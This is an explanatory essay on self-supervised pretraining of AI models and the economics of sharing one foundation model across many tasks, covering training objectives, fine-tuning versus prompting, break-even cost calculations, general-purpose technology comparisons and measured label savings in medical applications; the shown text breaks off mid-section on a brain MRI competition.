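# Self-supervised pretraining as a shared foundation: how reusing one model changes the economics of AI development

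## How self-supervised pretraining works and how one model comes to serve many tasks

Self-supervised pretraining trains an AI model on raw data, such as books or web pages, by having it predict some parts of the data from other parts, so nobody has to label the data with correct answers first. The organisation that does this training, the model developer, produces one large general model, which it or others can then adapt to particular jobs like translating documents or sorting customer complaints. Since about 2019, most leading language systems have started this way. The method matters economically because the most expensive training happens once, in the shared model. An application builder (an organisation that adapts the model for its own product) does only the remaining work, and how much remains depends a good deal on how the technique works.

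### One dataset and one model for each task

Before pretraining became common, teams built a separate system for each language task. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (Collobert, Weston and colleagues, 2011) describes this practice across four standard tasks: tagging each word's part of speech, dividing sentences into phrases, finding the names of people and places, and working out who did what to whom (in "John ate the apple", John does the eating). Each task had its own labelled data, meaning examples that people had marked with the right answer. The training sets contained about 912,000 words and punctuation marks for parts of speech, about 204,000 for names, and about 950,000 for who did what to whom. News stories with only the names marked could not train a part-of-speech tagger, so people had to label data again for each new task.

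Besides labels, these systems needed "features", the facts about a word that the learning program would use. Researchers designed these by hand. One leading system for finding names in text used prefixes and suffixes, a large list of known names, and the output of two other name-finding systems. To identify who did what in a sentence, a system first needed a diagram of the sentence's grammar, from which it extracted features such as the path between a phrase and its verb. Collobert and colleagues noted that researchers chose features by linguistic intuition and then trial and error, that they had to start again for every new task, and that harder tasks required more of this work.

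Computer vision researchers found a partial solution. They trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then trained the same network further on a different visual task. This was already pretraining, and it worked well enough to become common practice. In the Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) point out that people have to label every extra image, so the annotation budget limits how far this pretraining can go, however many unlabelled photographs exist. They give no figure for that limit. They add that a model trained to choose from a fixed list of labels may learn less than one trained to predict parts of the input.

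### Where the training signal comes from

Self-supervision needs no labeller because it takes the right answers from the data. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced Google's language model of that name, uses the example sentence "my dog is hairy". In the hidden-word version of self-supervision, a program covers "hairy" and gives the model "my dog is" followed by a blank. The model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and it outputs a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. Suppose it gives "hairy" a probability of 2%. The program has the hidden word, so it can compute a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of that word's probability, here −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. If the model later gives "hairy" 20%, the penalty falls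 to 1.6. The program could also have covered "dog", which would have left the model words on both sides of the blank to use.

The next-word version needs no blank. The model sees only what came before, so from "my" it has to predict "dog", from "my dog" it has to predict "is", and from "my dog is" it has to predict "hairy". A sentence of four words has yielded three problems with known answers, and a long novel yields a hundred thousand or more. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the 2018 paper on OpenAI's first GPT model, write the goal as making this sum as large as possible:

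L(U) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here U is the text, uᵢ is its i-th token (a word or part of one), k is the number of earlier tokens the model uses as context, and Θ is the weights. Apart from the minus sign, this is the same penalty as before, summed over every token in the text, and it doesn't include any task or label.

Because raw text costs little to use, training sets could grow. Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, about 3,600 times the size of the part-of-speech set above. Their program picks 15% of the tokens for prediction. Of these, it blanks out most, replaces a tenth with random words ("my dog is apple") and leaves another tenth unchanged. It does not blank out all of them because blanks never appear in the texts the model will later process. The mix also forces the model to keep a usable representation of every word, since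 it might have to predict any of them.

A hidden-word model benefits from seeing the text on both sides of a gap. When Devlin and colleagues trained a comparable model from left to right only, it scored 77.8 at locating answers in a passage, compared with 87.9 for the hidden-word model. But a hidden-word model learns from predicting only 15% of the tokens in each pass, and it fills gaps rather than writing. A next-word model can continue any text it is given, and prompting depends on this ability.

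### Why predicting text teaches other skills

The argument for training a model to predict the next word, a task with little commercial value in itself, is that predicting well requires many other abilities. To finish "The plot dragged, the acting was wooden, and on the whole I thought it was", a model has to recognize that the reviewer disliked the film. To finish "Anna gave Tom the car keys because she had decided not to", it helps to know who "she" is. Being able to translate helps a model predict the text of a page that explains French phrases to English readers. Bommasani and colleagues call a training task "domain complete" if it requires abilities that are useful across a field. They contrast next-word prediction with training on sentiment labels, which may teach little beyond sentiment. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced the model GPT-2,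 similarly says that varied web text contains "naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks".

Radford and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. First, they measured how well the model could do tasks during pretraining, before it had seen any labelled examples. To classify a film review, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability as the next word. To resolve an ambiguous pronoun, they substituted each candidate in turn and chose the one that made the rest of the sentence more probable. Scores on these tests rose steadily as pretraining went on. Second, they trained a network of the same design on the labelled tasks without pretraining, and the average score fell from 74.7 to 59.9. The score fell only from 82.3 to 79.4 on one test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, but from 82.0 to 30.9 on another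 that asks how similar two sentences are.

Prediction therefore teaches transferable skills, at least for tasks of this kind. But a developer cannot use this argument to work out which skills a model will learn, or how well. Bommasani and colleagues concede that it is not obvious in advance which training exercises produce broad abilities. A model can also continue text well and still have odd gaps. OpenAI reported that GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water, though its prose often stayed coherent for a page or more.

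### Fine-tuning and prompting

Adaptation covers everything people do to make a pretrained model serve a particular task. Its two main forms differ in whether the weights change.

In fine-tuning, a team copies the pretrained network, adds a small output layer, and continues training on labelled examples of its own task. To sort film reviews into positive and negative with the smaller version of BERT, the new layer needs two weights for each of the network's 768 output values, or 1,536 in all, compared with 110 million in the pretrained model. Training then adjusts all of these weights, though later variants of fine-tuning change only a small fraction of them. Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any of their results in an hour or less on one of Google's AI processors, after a pretraining run of four days on at least sixteen chips. Each task ends up with its own altered copy of the network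 and still needs labelled data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, puts the typical requirement at thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. How far pretraining reduces that number has to be measured.

Prompting puts the task in the model's input and leaves its weights unchanged. To translate an English word into French, a user can write a few English words with their French equivalents, followed by the new word. The model predicts what comes next, as it did in training, and the examples make the French word the likely continuation. Brown and colleagues distinguish "few-shot" prompts, which usually held 10 to 100 worked examples in their experiments, from "one-shot" prompts with a single example and "zero-shot" prompts with only an instruction. Even adding "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") to the end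 of an article can get a model to summarise it. Brown and colleagues leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it encountered in pretraining.

Full fine-tuning and prompting differ in the access a developer must give customers. Full fine-tuning requires access to the weights, or at least to a service that updates them. Prompting requires only a way to send text to the model and receive text back, so a developer can sell use of the model without handing over its weights.

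### From word vectors to GPT-3

The first thing people could reuse widely was a set of features. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained very simple networks at Google either to predict a word from its neighbours (four on each side worked best) or to predict the neighbours from the word. They then kept the vector, or list of numbers, that the network had learned for each word. Words used in similar ways got similar vectors, and arithmetic on them gave sensible results. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector closest to that of "queen". Training on 1.6 billion words took less than a day, and other researchers could use the vectors in their own systems in place of hand-made features. Collobert and colleagues had already reused representations in a similar way in 2011, applying what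 a network learned from about 852 million words of unlabelled text to their four tasks. But each word had the same vector in every sentence, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money shared one, and each task still needed its own network to use the vectors.

In 2018, the first GPT and BERT reused the whole pretrained network, adding little more than an output layer. To test whether the layers beyond the word vectors were useful, Radford and colleagues varied how many of GPT's pretrained layers they transferred. Each additional layer improved results, by up to nine points in total on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT used a single design to set new records on eleven language tasks, several of which had previously had their own architectures.

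People could use GPT-3, in 2020, without training it further. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) had tried this with GPT-2 a year earlier, with weak results. GPT-2 wrote answers to questions about a passage and scored 55 points on CoQA, a reading-comprehension test, more than 35 points below the best fine-tuned systems. GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights to GPT-2's 1.5 billion, scored 81.5 on the same test with only an instruction and 85.0 with a prompt full of examples. With examples in the prompt, it also answered 71.2% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA correctly, as good as any fine-tuned model working without reference documents. It did badly on other tasks, including some reading tests and judging whether one statement follows from another, so in 2020 prompting could replace fine-tuning only on some tasks. Brown and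 colleagues also trained a series of smaller models and found that examples in the prompt tended to help larger models more, which gave developers a reason to build larger ones.

### Foundation models and post-training

The 2021 Stanford report by Bommasani and colleagues named this class of model. It defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, that people can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks. Its examples include BERT and GPT-3, but also CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, so the definition is not limited to language. The report also calls such a model an incomplete "intermediary asset" that people should generally not use directly. *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), an essay from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), explains that the name was chosen over "pretrained model", "platform model" and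 others after weeks of debate, partly because a foundation on its own is "fundamentally unfinished".

How strong that claim is depends on what counts as adaptation. It was clearly true of BERT, which needed further training before it could classify film reviews. It holds for GPT-3 only because the Stanford paper counts a prompt as adaptation, so that typing a question is enough to complete the model. In practice, someone still has to decide what the model is for, supply what it lacks for that purpose and check the result. How much work this takes varies enormously from one application to the next.

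A network trained only to predict the next word continues whatever text it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore train today's models further before release, in a stage called post-training. This usually involves example answers written by people, human judgements about which of two answers is better, and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens the ones that score well, for instance because a piece of code passes its tests. Early versions of post-training existed by 2021, when Bommasani and colleagues mentioned fine-tuning on carefully chosen texts to reduce harmful output. Much of post-training is technically fine-tuning, but the developer does it once for all users, whereas an application builder fine-tunes for one product. Post-training also brings back human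 labour, so "self-supervised" describes only the first stage of a current model's training.

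## The argument that sharing one model lowers the cost of building AI systems

The economic case for sharing a pretrained model is that if enough users split its cost, each pays less than they would to build a system from scratch. Engineers outside language AI now make the same case. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026), a paper on simplified simulations of physical installations, explains that engineers used to calibrate each simulation with on-site experiments, so the total cost grew in proportion to the number of sites. That was acceptable for one research facility but "fatal" for a fleet. Pretraining on data from many sites would let engineers calibrate a simulation for a new site with days of data instead of months.

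### Fixed costs, marginal costs and goods that many people can use at once

A fixed cost is paid once, regardless of how much a product is used, and a marginal cost is the cost of each further use. A newspaper pays its reporters the same whether it sells a thousand copies or a million, but each copy requires more paper and ink. Pretraining is a fixed cost. Adaptation is a marginal cost when the unit is a task, since each new task requires another adaptation. Inference, or running the trained model to produce outputs, is a marginal cost of each answer. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, divide the costs similarly, into a large fixed cost, an additional cost for each fine-tuned version, and a low cost of operation.

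When the fixed cost is high, the average cost falls as output grows, which economists call an economy of scale. An economy of scope exists when one firm can make several products for less than separate firms would spend on them. Vipra and Korinek give the example of a language model that can plan holidays and find errors in code. Scope is the newer part of the argument. Ordinary software already had economies of scale, because a translation program costs the same to write however many people use it, but that program was little help to a company that wanted to sort customer complaints.

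A model can be shared because its weights are what economists call a non-rival good, which any number of people can use at the same time. Romer (1989), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, explains the idea with the example of a disk drive. A firm spends 10,000 engineering hours on the design, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. A model's weights resemble the design because copying them costs almost nothing compared with producing them. The chips that run the model resemble the factory because the capacity used for one customer's request is unavailable to anyone else during that time.

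Romer also shows why non-rival goods are difficult to sell. If competition pushed the price of disk drives down to their marginal cost, the revenue would cover the factory and wages but not the design. A private firm will therefore pay for a design only if it can charge more than marginal cost, which requires excluding people who don't pay. An AI developer can do this fairly easily by keeping its model's weights on its own servers.

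### The break-even number

Suppose that builders want AI systems for N different tasks. Let S be the cost of building one separate system, P the cost of pretraining a shared model, and a the cost of adapting it to one task. The two totals are:

Separate systems: N × S

Systems on a shared model: P + N × a

Sharing is cheaper when P + N × a is less than N × S. Subtracting N × a from both sides leaves P < N × (S − a), so the number of tasks has to satisfy:

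N > P / (S − a)

Each task that moves to the shared model saves S − a, where S is the cost of building a separate system and a is the cost of adapting the shared model. Sharing lowers the total cost only if these savings add up to more than the cost of pretraining. If adaptation costs as much as a separate system, no number of tasks will recover the cost of pretraining.

In an invented example, building a separate system for one task costs $250,000, pretraining a shared model costs $100 million, and adapting that model to one task costs $20,000. Before counting pretraining, each adaptation saves $230,000 over building a separate system. Dividing $100 million by $230,000 gives 434.8, so sharing one model is cheaper overall for 435 or more tasks.

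| Tasks | Total for separate systems | Total with a shared model | Average per task with a shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $25 million | $102 million | $1,020,000 |
| 435 | $108.75 million | $108.7 million | $249,885 |
| 1,000 | $250 million | $120 million | $120,000 |
| 10,000 | $2.5 billion | $300 million | $30,000 |

The average cost is P/N + a, so it cannot fall below the $20,000 for adaptation. By 10,000 tasks, pretraining adds only $10,000 to the cost of each system, and making adaptation cheaper would lower the average more than finding more users. The break-even number is also sensitive to the adaptation cost. At $200,000 per adaptation, sharing would need 2,000 tasks to break even.

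Buss, Day-Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Fast Calorimeter Shower Generation via Multi-Geometry Pre-training*, applied the same formula to measured computing requirements. Particle physicists use neural networks to imitate slow simulations of calorimeters, the instruments that measure a particle's energy, and each new calorimeter design has needed its own network. Pretraining on 10,000 artificial designs took 852 hours of processor time. Fine-tuning for a realistic new detector took 125 hours, and training from scratch to similar accuracy took 304. The break-even number is 852 / (304 − 125), or about five detectors. It rises to eleven if the comparison instead counts the computing needed to simulate the training data. A much smaller pretraining set broke even on the first detector, though the resulting network was less accurate when it had little data from the new detector. The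 estimate of five assumes that further detectors would need the same amount of computing as the single one Buss and colleagues measured.

For language, Bommasani and colleagues used published energy estimates to work out a hypothetical case in which BERT would have to serve about 80 tasks before it used less energy than training a new model for each. They warn that some foundation models may never save energy, however many tasks share them. Both calculations leave out wages and the cost of labelling data, and both involve models far less expensive than today's largest.

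### Replacing the shared model every year

So far the developer has paid for pretraining only once. Suppose it has to replace the model every year for another $100 million, perhaps because competitors have released better ones. If builders leave their finished applications on the old model and use the new one only for new applications, each year's model has to recover its own cost, which takes 435 new tasks every year instead of 435 in total.

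Sharing saves less if every application has to move to each year's new model. Over five years, the shared route then costs 5 × (P + N × a), while separate systems that last the whole period still cost N × S. Sharing is cheaper only if N exceeds 5P / (S − 5a), which is $500 million divided by $150,000, so it takes at least 3,334 tasks. At 1,000 tasks, sharing becomes more expensive, at $600 million against $250 million. At 10,000 tasks it is still cheaper, but the average cost per task rises from $30,000 to $150,000. After twelve and a half years, adaptation alone would cost as much per task as a separate system.

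This calculation overstates the cost of sharing, because builders can usually keep their test cases and data when they move to a new model. If each later move cost $5,000, the five-year break-even would fall to 2,381 tasks. Separate systems age too, and if builders had to rebuild them every year at full cost, the break-even would return to 435 tasks. A new model may also do the job better, which isn't counted in a comparison of costs alone.

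How much work carries over depends partly on where the new model comes from. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that a builder learns how one family of models behaves and fails, which makes the next model in that family cheaper to adapt, and that the builder loses some of this knowledge when switching to another developer. People who make tools for adapting models can also have to repeat work when the base model is replaced. *ZeroMAG* (2026) describes a method that generates small sets of added weights for models of brain recordings. The method saves 13 minutes of computation on each new target, but its preliminary training has to be repeated for every separately trained base model. If that training took 100 hours, it would take 462 targets per base model to recover that time.

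### Society's total cost and the builder's cost of entry

The claim that foundation models make AI cheaper can mean that a model's developer and everyone who builds on it spend less in total, or that a single builder needs less money to start. People often treat these as the same claim, but either can be true without the other.

If the developer in the invented example gives the model away and there are 100 tasks, each builder pays $20,000 instead of $250,000, which cuts the cost of entry by 92%. But the total cost rises from $25 million to $102 million, and the developer's investors lose $100 million. If there are 10,000 tasks and the developer charges each builder $225,000 for access, the total cost falls by $2.2 billion, but each builder still needs $245,000 and the developer keeps $2.15 billion of the saving.

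The total cost also depends on how many developers pretrain their own model. Ten developers would together spend $1 billion on pretraining, and 1,000 tasks would no longer be enough to justify that cost. Vipra and Korinek note that a single producer would avoid this duplication but gain substantial market power, the usual problem with a natural monopoly (a market that one firm can supply most cheaply).

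Lower entry costs also increase the number of tasks for which systems are built, which the formula treats as fixed. Suppose that 300 tasks are worth more than $250,000 each to the people who want them done, and another 9,700 are worth only $50,000 each. Without a shared model, each system costs $250,000, so builders make only 300, for $75 million. With a shared model, they can make all 10,000 for $300 million. Total spending quadruples, but the 9,700 new systems are worth $485 million and add only $225 million to it. The $2.5 billion that 10,000 separate systems would have cost is the wrong baseline, because most of them would not have been built. Pretraining is justified only because of the new systems, since the original 300 tasks alone would not have been enough.

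Meanwhile, the cost of entry has risen for companies that want to make the shared model. A company could once supply a complete AI system for $250,000. It still can, but its competitors now spend $20,000 plus a fee to build on a shared model, and supplying that model would take $100 million, 400 times as much as the complete system. A newcomer would also need a great many users before its average cost matched that of an established developer. Spending more on pretraining can raise the cost of entry for model developers while lowering it for builders, because larger models tend to make better use of prompts and may leave builders with less to do.

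### Four premises

The argument that builders will save money rests on four premises, each of which evidence could refute.

1. Pretraining transfers to the task. A pretrained model must do the job better than a model trained from scratch on the same task data, or equally well with less. The premise fails for a task if a fair comparison shows no such advantage. Pretraining can even get in the way. When Buss and colleagues pretrained on four realistic detectors and fine-tuned on a very different one, the error in how energy was spread along the detector's depth grew as they added data beyond 1,000 examples. They traced the fault to the part of the system that predicts how many points each layer contains.

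2. Adaptation is cheap. The figure for a has to include everything a builder spends: staff time, labelled data, computing, testing and the work of connecting the model to other software. Accounts from builders showing that all this costs about as much as a separate system would refute the premise. A large saving on one input is not enough. Fine-tuning let Buss and colleagues use a hundredth of the data from the new detector, but it cut processor time only by a factor of 2.4. A general model may also cost more to run than a small specialised one. At a tenth of a cent more per answer, 230 million answers would use up the whole $230,000 saving.

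3. Enough uses share the fixed cost. What counts is the number of tasks that one model serves before its developer replaces it. The premise fails if that number stays below break-even, either because demand is small or because too many developers divide it among themselves. Sales alone cannot settle the matter, since investors may be covering a loss.

4. Builders get access at a price that leaves them the saving. In the example with 10,000 tasks, the developer needs at least $10,000 from each to recover its costs, and a builder gains nothing if the fee reaches $230,000. The cost model cannot determine where in that range the price will settle. Evidence that fees and adaptation together cost builders as much as separate systems would refute the premise, even if society as a whole were saving billions.

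If only the last premise is false, sharing still lowers the total cost, but the developer keeps the savings. If only the third is false, builders benefit for as long as someone else is willing to pay for pretraining.

### The comparison with steam, electricity and computer chips

Economists have studied shared technologies of this kind. In *General Purpose Technologies* (1992, published as an article in 1995), Bresnahan and Trajtenberg identify three features of technologies such as the steam engine and the electric motor. Many industries use them, they keep improving, and improvements in the technology and innovation by its users each make the other more worthwhile. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the horsepower in American manufacturing around 1900 and more than 80% by 1930. Much of the benefit came from redesigning factories. Steam power reached machines through belts and shafts,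 so the machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine. With electric motors, factory owners could put machines wherever the work required.

Their account of computer chips is an even closer parallel. A digital watch uses a chain of identical electronic switches to do what a mechanical watch does with a few gears, so it needs many more parts. But gears come in many shapes and sizes, whereas manufacturers can make one standard switch in enormous numbers, and the savings outweigh the inefficiency of the design. A foundation model is likewise an extravagant way to sort film reviews, but it can still be the cheapest way if its cost is spread across thousands of other tasks.

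Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also explain why a market may make too little of such a technology. If its producer charges only marginal cost, users have every reason to build on it, but the producer earns nothing from improving it. A higher price rewards the producer but discourages users from innovating, so no single price gives both sides the full return on their work. Each new user also helps finance improvements that benefit all the others, but has no reason to consider this when deciding whether to join. In their model, both sides therefore innovate less than would be best for society. This makes the fourth premise above a serious problem for any technology of this type, even one that clearly lowers total costs.

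Researchers are still debating whether AI belongs in this class. Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025), in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, a paper for the OECD, conclude that generative AI appears to have all three features, and Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) find "suggestive evidence" for this. Bresnahan (2024), in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, is more reserved about AI in general, because its early commercial uses were very profitable but narrow, and spreading it across many sectors will require some new inventions. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024), in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, stress the cost of "co-invention", the changes users have to work out for themselves before a new technology becomes useful to them. For a hospital, that might mean reorganising how doctors check and sign their notes. Such costs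 belong in the term *a*, but a price list for fine-tuning would omit them. The historical comparison makes large gains plausible, but it does not provide a value for any term in the formula.

### What the Stanford economists expected

In the economics chapter of the 2021 report by Bommasani and colleagues, Munyikwa, Lee and Brynjolfsson wrote that foundation models had the main features of a general-purpose technology, though they were not yet used everywhere. They wrote that easy adaptation could spread opportunities widely, or ownership of data and models could concentrate income and decision-making in a few firms. They held that the choices of policymakers, managers and others would help determine which happened.

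They were more definite about who would have the best models, and thought the gap between industry's private models and those open to the community would probably remain large because pretraining needs so much data and computing. That reasoning works for volunteer groups, which have to raise the money themselves, but it applies less to a large company that pays for pretraining and then releases the weights, as Alibaba has done with its Qwen models. Hugging Face, a website where people share models, has counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen, according to the November 2026 revision of the paper by Xu and colleagues. Adaptation of these models has therefore become highly decentralized, but one very large firm still does the pretraining.

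## How much labelled data pretraining saves

Researchers can test whether pretraining transfers to a task by counting the labelled examples it saves. If a network trained from scratch needs 1,000 labelled scans to reach the same accuracy that a pretrained network reaches with 300, pretraining has saved 700 labels. Measured savings range from none to needing hundreds of times less data. Much of this variation depends on how much task data the application builder already has and how closely the task resembles the pretraining data.

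### Effective data transferred

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data. They trained transformers (the kind of neural network behind GPT and BERT) of many sizes to predict Python code, some from scratch and others after pretraining on English text. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size trained from scratch would have needed to predict code equally well. They called this extra amount the "effective data transferred".

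As long as Python was scarce, one formula fitted the results well:

T = k × F^α × N^β

T is the effective data transferred and F is the amount of Python available for fine-tuning, both in characters. N is the number of model weights, excluding those that encode vocabulary and word position. The fitted values for transfer from English to Python were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 40 million weights trained on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula multiplies 19,000 by 300,000 to the power 0.18 (about 9.7) and by 40 million to the power 0.38 (about 774). The result is roughly 142 million characters, so pretraining was worth about 475 times as much Python as the model received. Hernandez and colleagues' graph of their training runs shows a factor of about 1,000 for the same case, so the formula can be off by a factor of two.

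With ten times as much Python, T grows by a factor of only 1.5, to about 215 million characters. That is 72 times the Python supplied, down from 475 times, so the proportional saving shrinks quickly as task data increases. A model ten times larger raises T by a factor of 2.4, about as much as a hundredfold increase in Python would. Pretraining on material closer to Python also helps. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096, which would make T about 546 million characters in the original example, nearly four times as much as before.

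The Python in these experiments was unlabelled, so the experiments measure a saving in task data rather than in human labelling. Hernandez and colleagues said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for labelled tasks, or for anything other than English and Python.

### When pretraining stops helping, or hurts

The formula holds only while a model has less than a tenth of the Python it can make use of. Hernandez and colleagues set the full amount at the point where unlimited further data would improve predictions by about 1%. Above that tenth, a model trained from scratch learns from the code itself most of what pretraining would have given it, so pretraining helps less as the amount of Python grows.

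Pretraining eventually hurt the smallest models. Among models with 1 million weights, those trained from scratch predicted code better than pretrained ones once both had more than 100 million characters of Python to train on. The pretrained models did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a small model could use. Hernandez and colleagues called this "ossification", meaning pretraining had left the weights in a state that later training could not fully undo. They did not investigate whether better training settings would have solved the problem, and they thought large models might well behave differently.

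Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that long pretraining can also make weights so sensitive that fine-tuning destroys some of what the model already knew. This differs from ossification, in which weights adapt too little. They fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, from several stages of its pretraining to follow instructions. The copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction-following. To find out why, they pretrained much smaller models and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. They did not see the fine-tuning effect in a 7-billion-weight model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Their result is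 a reason to stop pretraining sooner, but it doesn't suggest that starting from scratch would work better.

### The transfer gap and later formulas

Hernandez and colleagues did not study how the benefit depends on the amount of pretraining. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, addressed this at the research group Epoch AI, using a formula that other researchers had developed for images:

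L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

L is the loss (the average penalty for wrong predictions on the new task), p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the loss that no amount of training can remove. The exponents are fitted separately from those above. As pretraining goes on, A × p^−α shrinks towards zero, but G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap, stays the same. Only more fine-tuning data can reduce the gap's effect on the loss.

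Barnett fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights 750 times, starting from different stages of its pretraining and using small samples of five kinds of data. The fitted gap, which more pretraining does not reduce, was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers, 0.60 for company emails, 1.31 for a statistics textbook and 2.57 for biographies of people in an invented universe. These numbers help a builder decide whether to pay for more pretraining or more examples. For the biographies, the term that pretraining does reduce, A × p^−α, is only about 0.05 by the end of pretraining, after 143,000 steps. Further pretraining would achieve almost nothing there, so a builder should collect more biographies. For the mathematics papers the same term is about 0.04, so further pretraining could still remove up to a fifth of the sum of the term and the gap.

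A small gap does not always mean that pretraining is useful. The fifth dataset, the genome of a house cat, had a gap of 0.55, smaller than the textbook's, although DNA is nothing like English. Barnett's explanation is that the sequence has little structure to learn, so failing to learn it adds little to the gap.

Later researchers still measure transfer, but their formulas disagree. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied small image models in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*. Their formula for the error adds separate terms for pretraining data, model size and fine-tuning data. Pretraining data had the largest effect. Under their formula, extra pretraining lowers the error by the same amount however many labelled images a builder has, whereas under Barnett's it helps less as the labelled data grows.

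Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, fitted the formula of Hernandez and colleagues to electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Pretraining saved data on all six tasks, and saved the most on those closest to the pretraining task. But the exponents followed a very different pattern from the earlier ones. Hernandez and colleagues had taken a small α as a sign that two kinds of data were close, whereas Li and colleagues got larger values on three closely related tasks (1.78 to 2.59) than on a more distant one, detecting structural heart disease (0.42). Their exponent for model size was negative, so smaller models saved proportionally more data. They had pretrained the models in this analysis on labelled ECGs, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a builder cannot use the 2021 exponents to work out how many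 labels a new project will need.

### Heart sounds and sleep recordings

Clinics produce far more recordings than experts have time to label, which makes medicine a practical test of pretraining. In *SS-DPPN*, Muna, Shawon and colleagues (2025) pretrained a network on unlabelled heart sounds and then trained it to detect murmurs. With 75% of the labels, a supervised baseline trained only on labelled examples came close to the performance the pretrained network reached with 25%. When both had 25% of the labels, the pretrained network led by more than 10% on the F1 score, which measures both how many murmurs a system finds and how well it avoids false alarms. The lead shrank as the number of labels grew.

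That threefold saving is probably a favourable estimate. The unlabelled recordings came from the same collection as the test, so the network was not tested on a new kind of data. One of its two parts had also already been pretrained on other data. A simpler version of the system, also pretrained on heart sounds, had an F1 score of 0.725, and changes to the network, the training objective and the classifier raised this to 0.868. If the supervised baseline lacked some of those improvements, they account for part of the apparent saving in labels.

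Estevan, Sierra-Torralba and colleagues (2025) made a more informative comparison in *A Systematic Evaluation of Self-Supervised Learning for Label-Efficient Sleep Staging*, using recordings from a headband with two forehead electrodes to identify sleep stages. Labelling one night can take a technician two hours, and trained scorers agree with one another only about 80% to 85% of the time, so accuracy above 80% roughly matches human scoring. The researchers, who work for the headband's manufacturer, had 128 labelled nights from healthy adults and 239 unlabelled nights that people over 60 had recorded at home.

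Researchers tried seven self-supervised methods on the unlabelled overnight recordings. Barlow Twins, which trains a network to produce similar output for two distorted versions of the same recording, did best when labels were scarcest. They also fine-tuned three ready-made foundation models: LaBraM and CBraMod for brain signals in general, and SleepFM for sleep.

| Starting point | Accuracy with 7.5% of labels | With 15% | With 20% | With all labels |
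|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 72.1% | 80.4% | 81.3% | 86.4% |
| Barlow Twins, pretrained on the same headband | 80.2% | 82.9% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| LaBraM | 75.0% | 80.0% | 81.2% | 84.8% |
| CBraMod | 74.0% | 78.8% | 81.9% | 86.1% |
| SleepFM | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.7% | 82.1% |

Barlow Twins reached the clinical range with half as many labels as the network without pretraining. The saving is modest in absolute terms, since 7.5% of 128 nights is about ten nights, or some 20 hours of one technician's time. With so few labels, results also varied by several points depending on which nights the researchers picked. When every night had labels, pretraining added less than one point.

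The ready-made models did much worse. At 7.5% of the labels, two of them scored two or three points higher than the network without pretraining, while SleepFM scored well below it. With all the labels, all three were less accurate than a network without pretraining. In a second experiment, which always tested on the same half of the labelled nights, none had an advantage of even one point. SleepFM was trained on the largest collection of sleep recordings of its kind, but those recordings came from sleep laboratories, which used many more sensors. Estevan and colleagues conclude that 239 nights from the right device were more useful than huge collections from other equipment. The ready-made models also had different internal designs, so the source of the data may not explain the whole gap.

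### Brain scans from another continent

*Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026) describes FOMO25, a 2025 competition for brain MRI models. Teams pretrained their models and then fine-tuned them on 21 cases to detect strokes caused by blocked blood vessels, 23 cases to outline a type of brain tumour, and 200 cases to estimate a person's age. The stroke and tumour cases came from India and the age cases from Boston, but the organisers made the task harder by testing the models on scans from Denmark.

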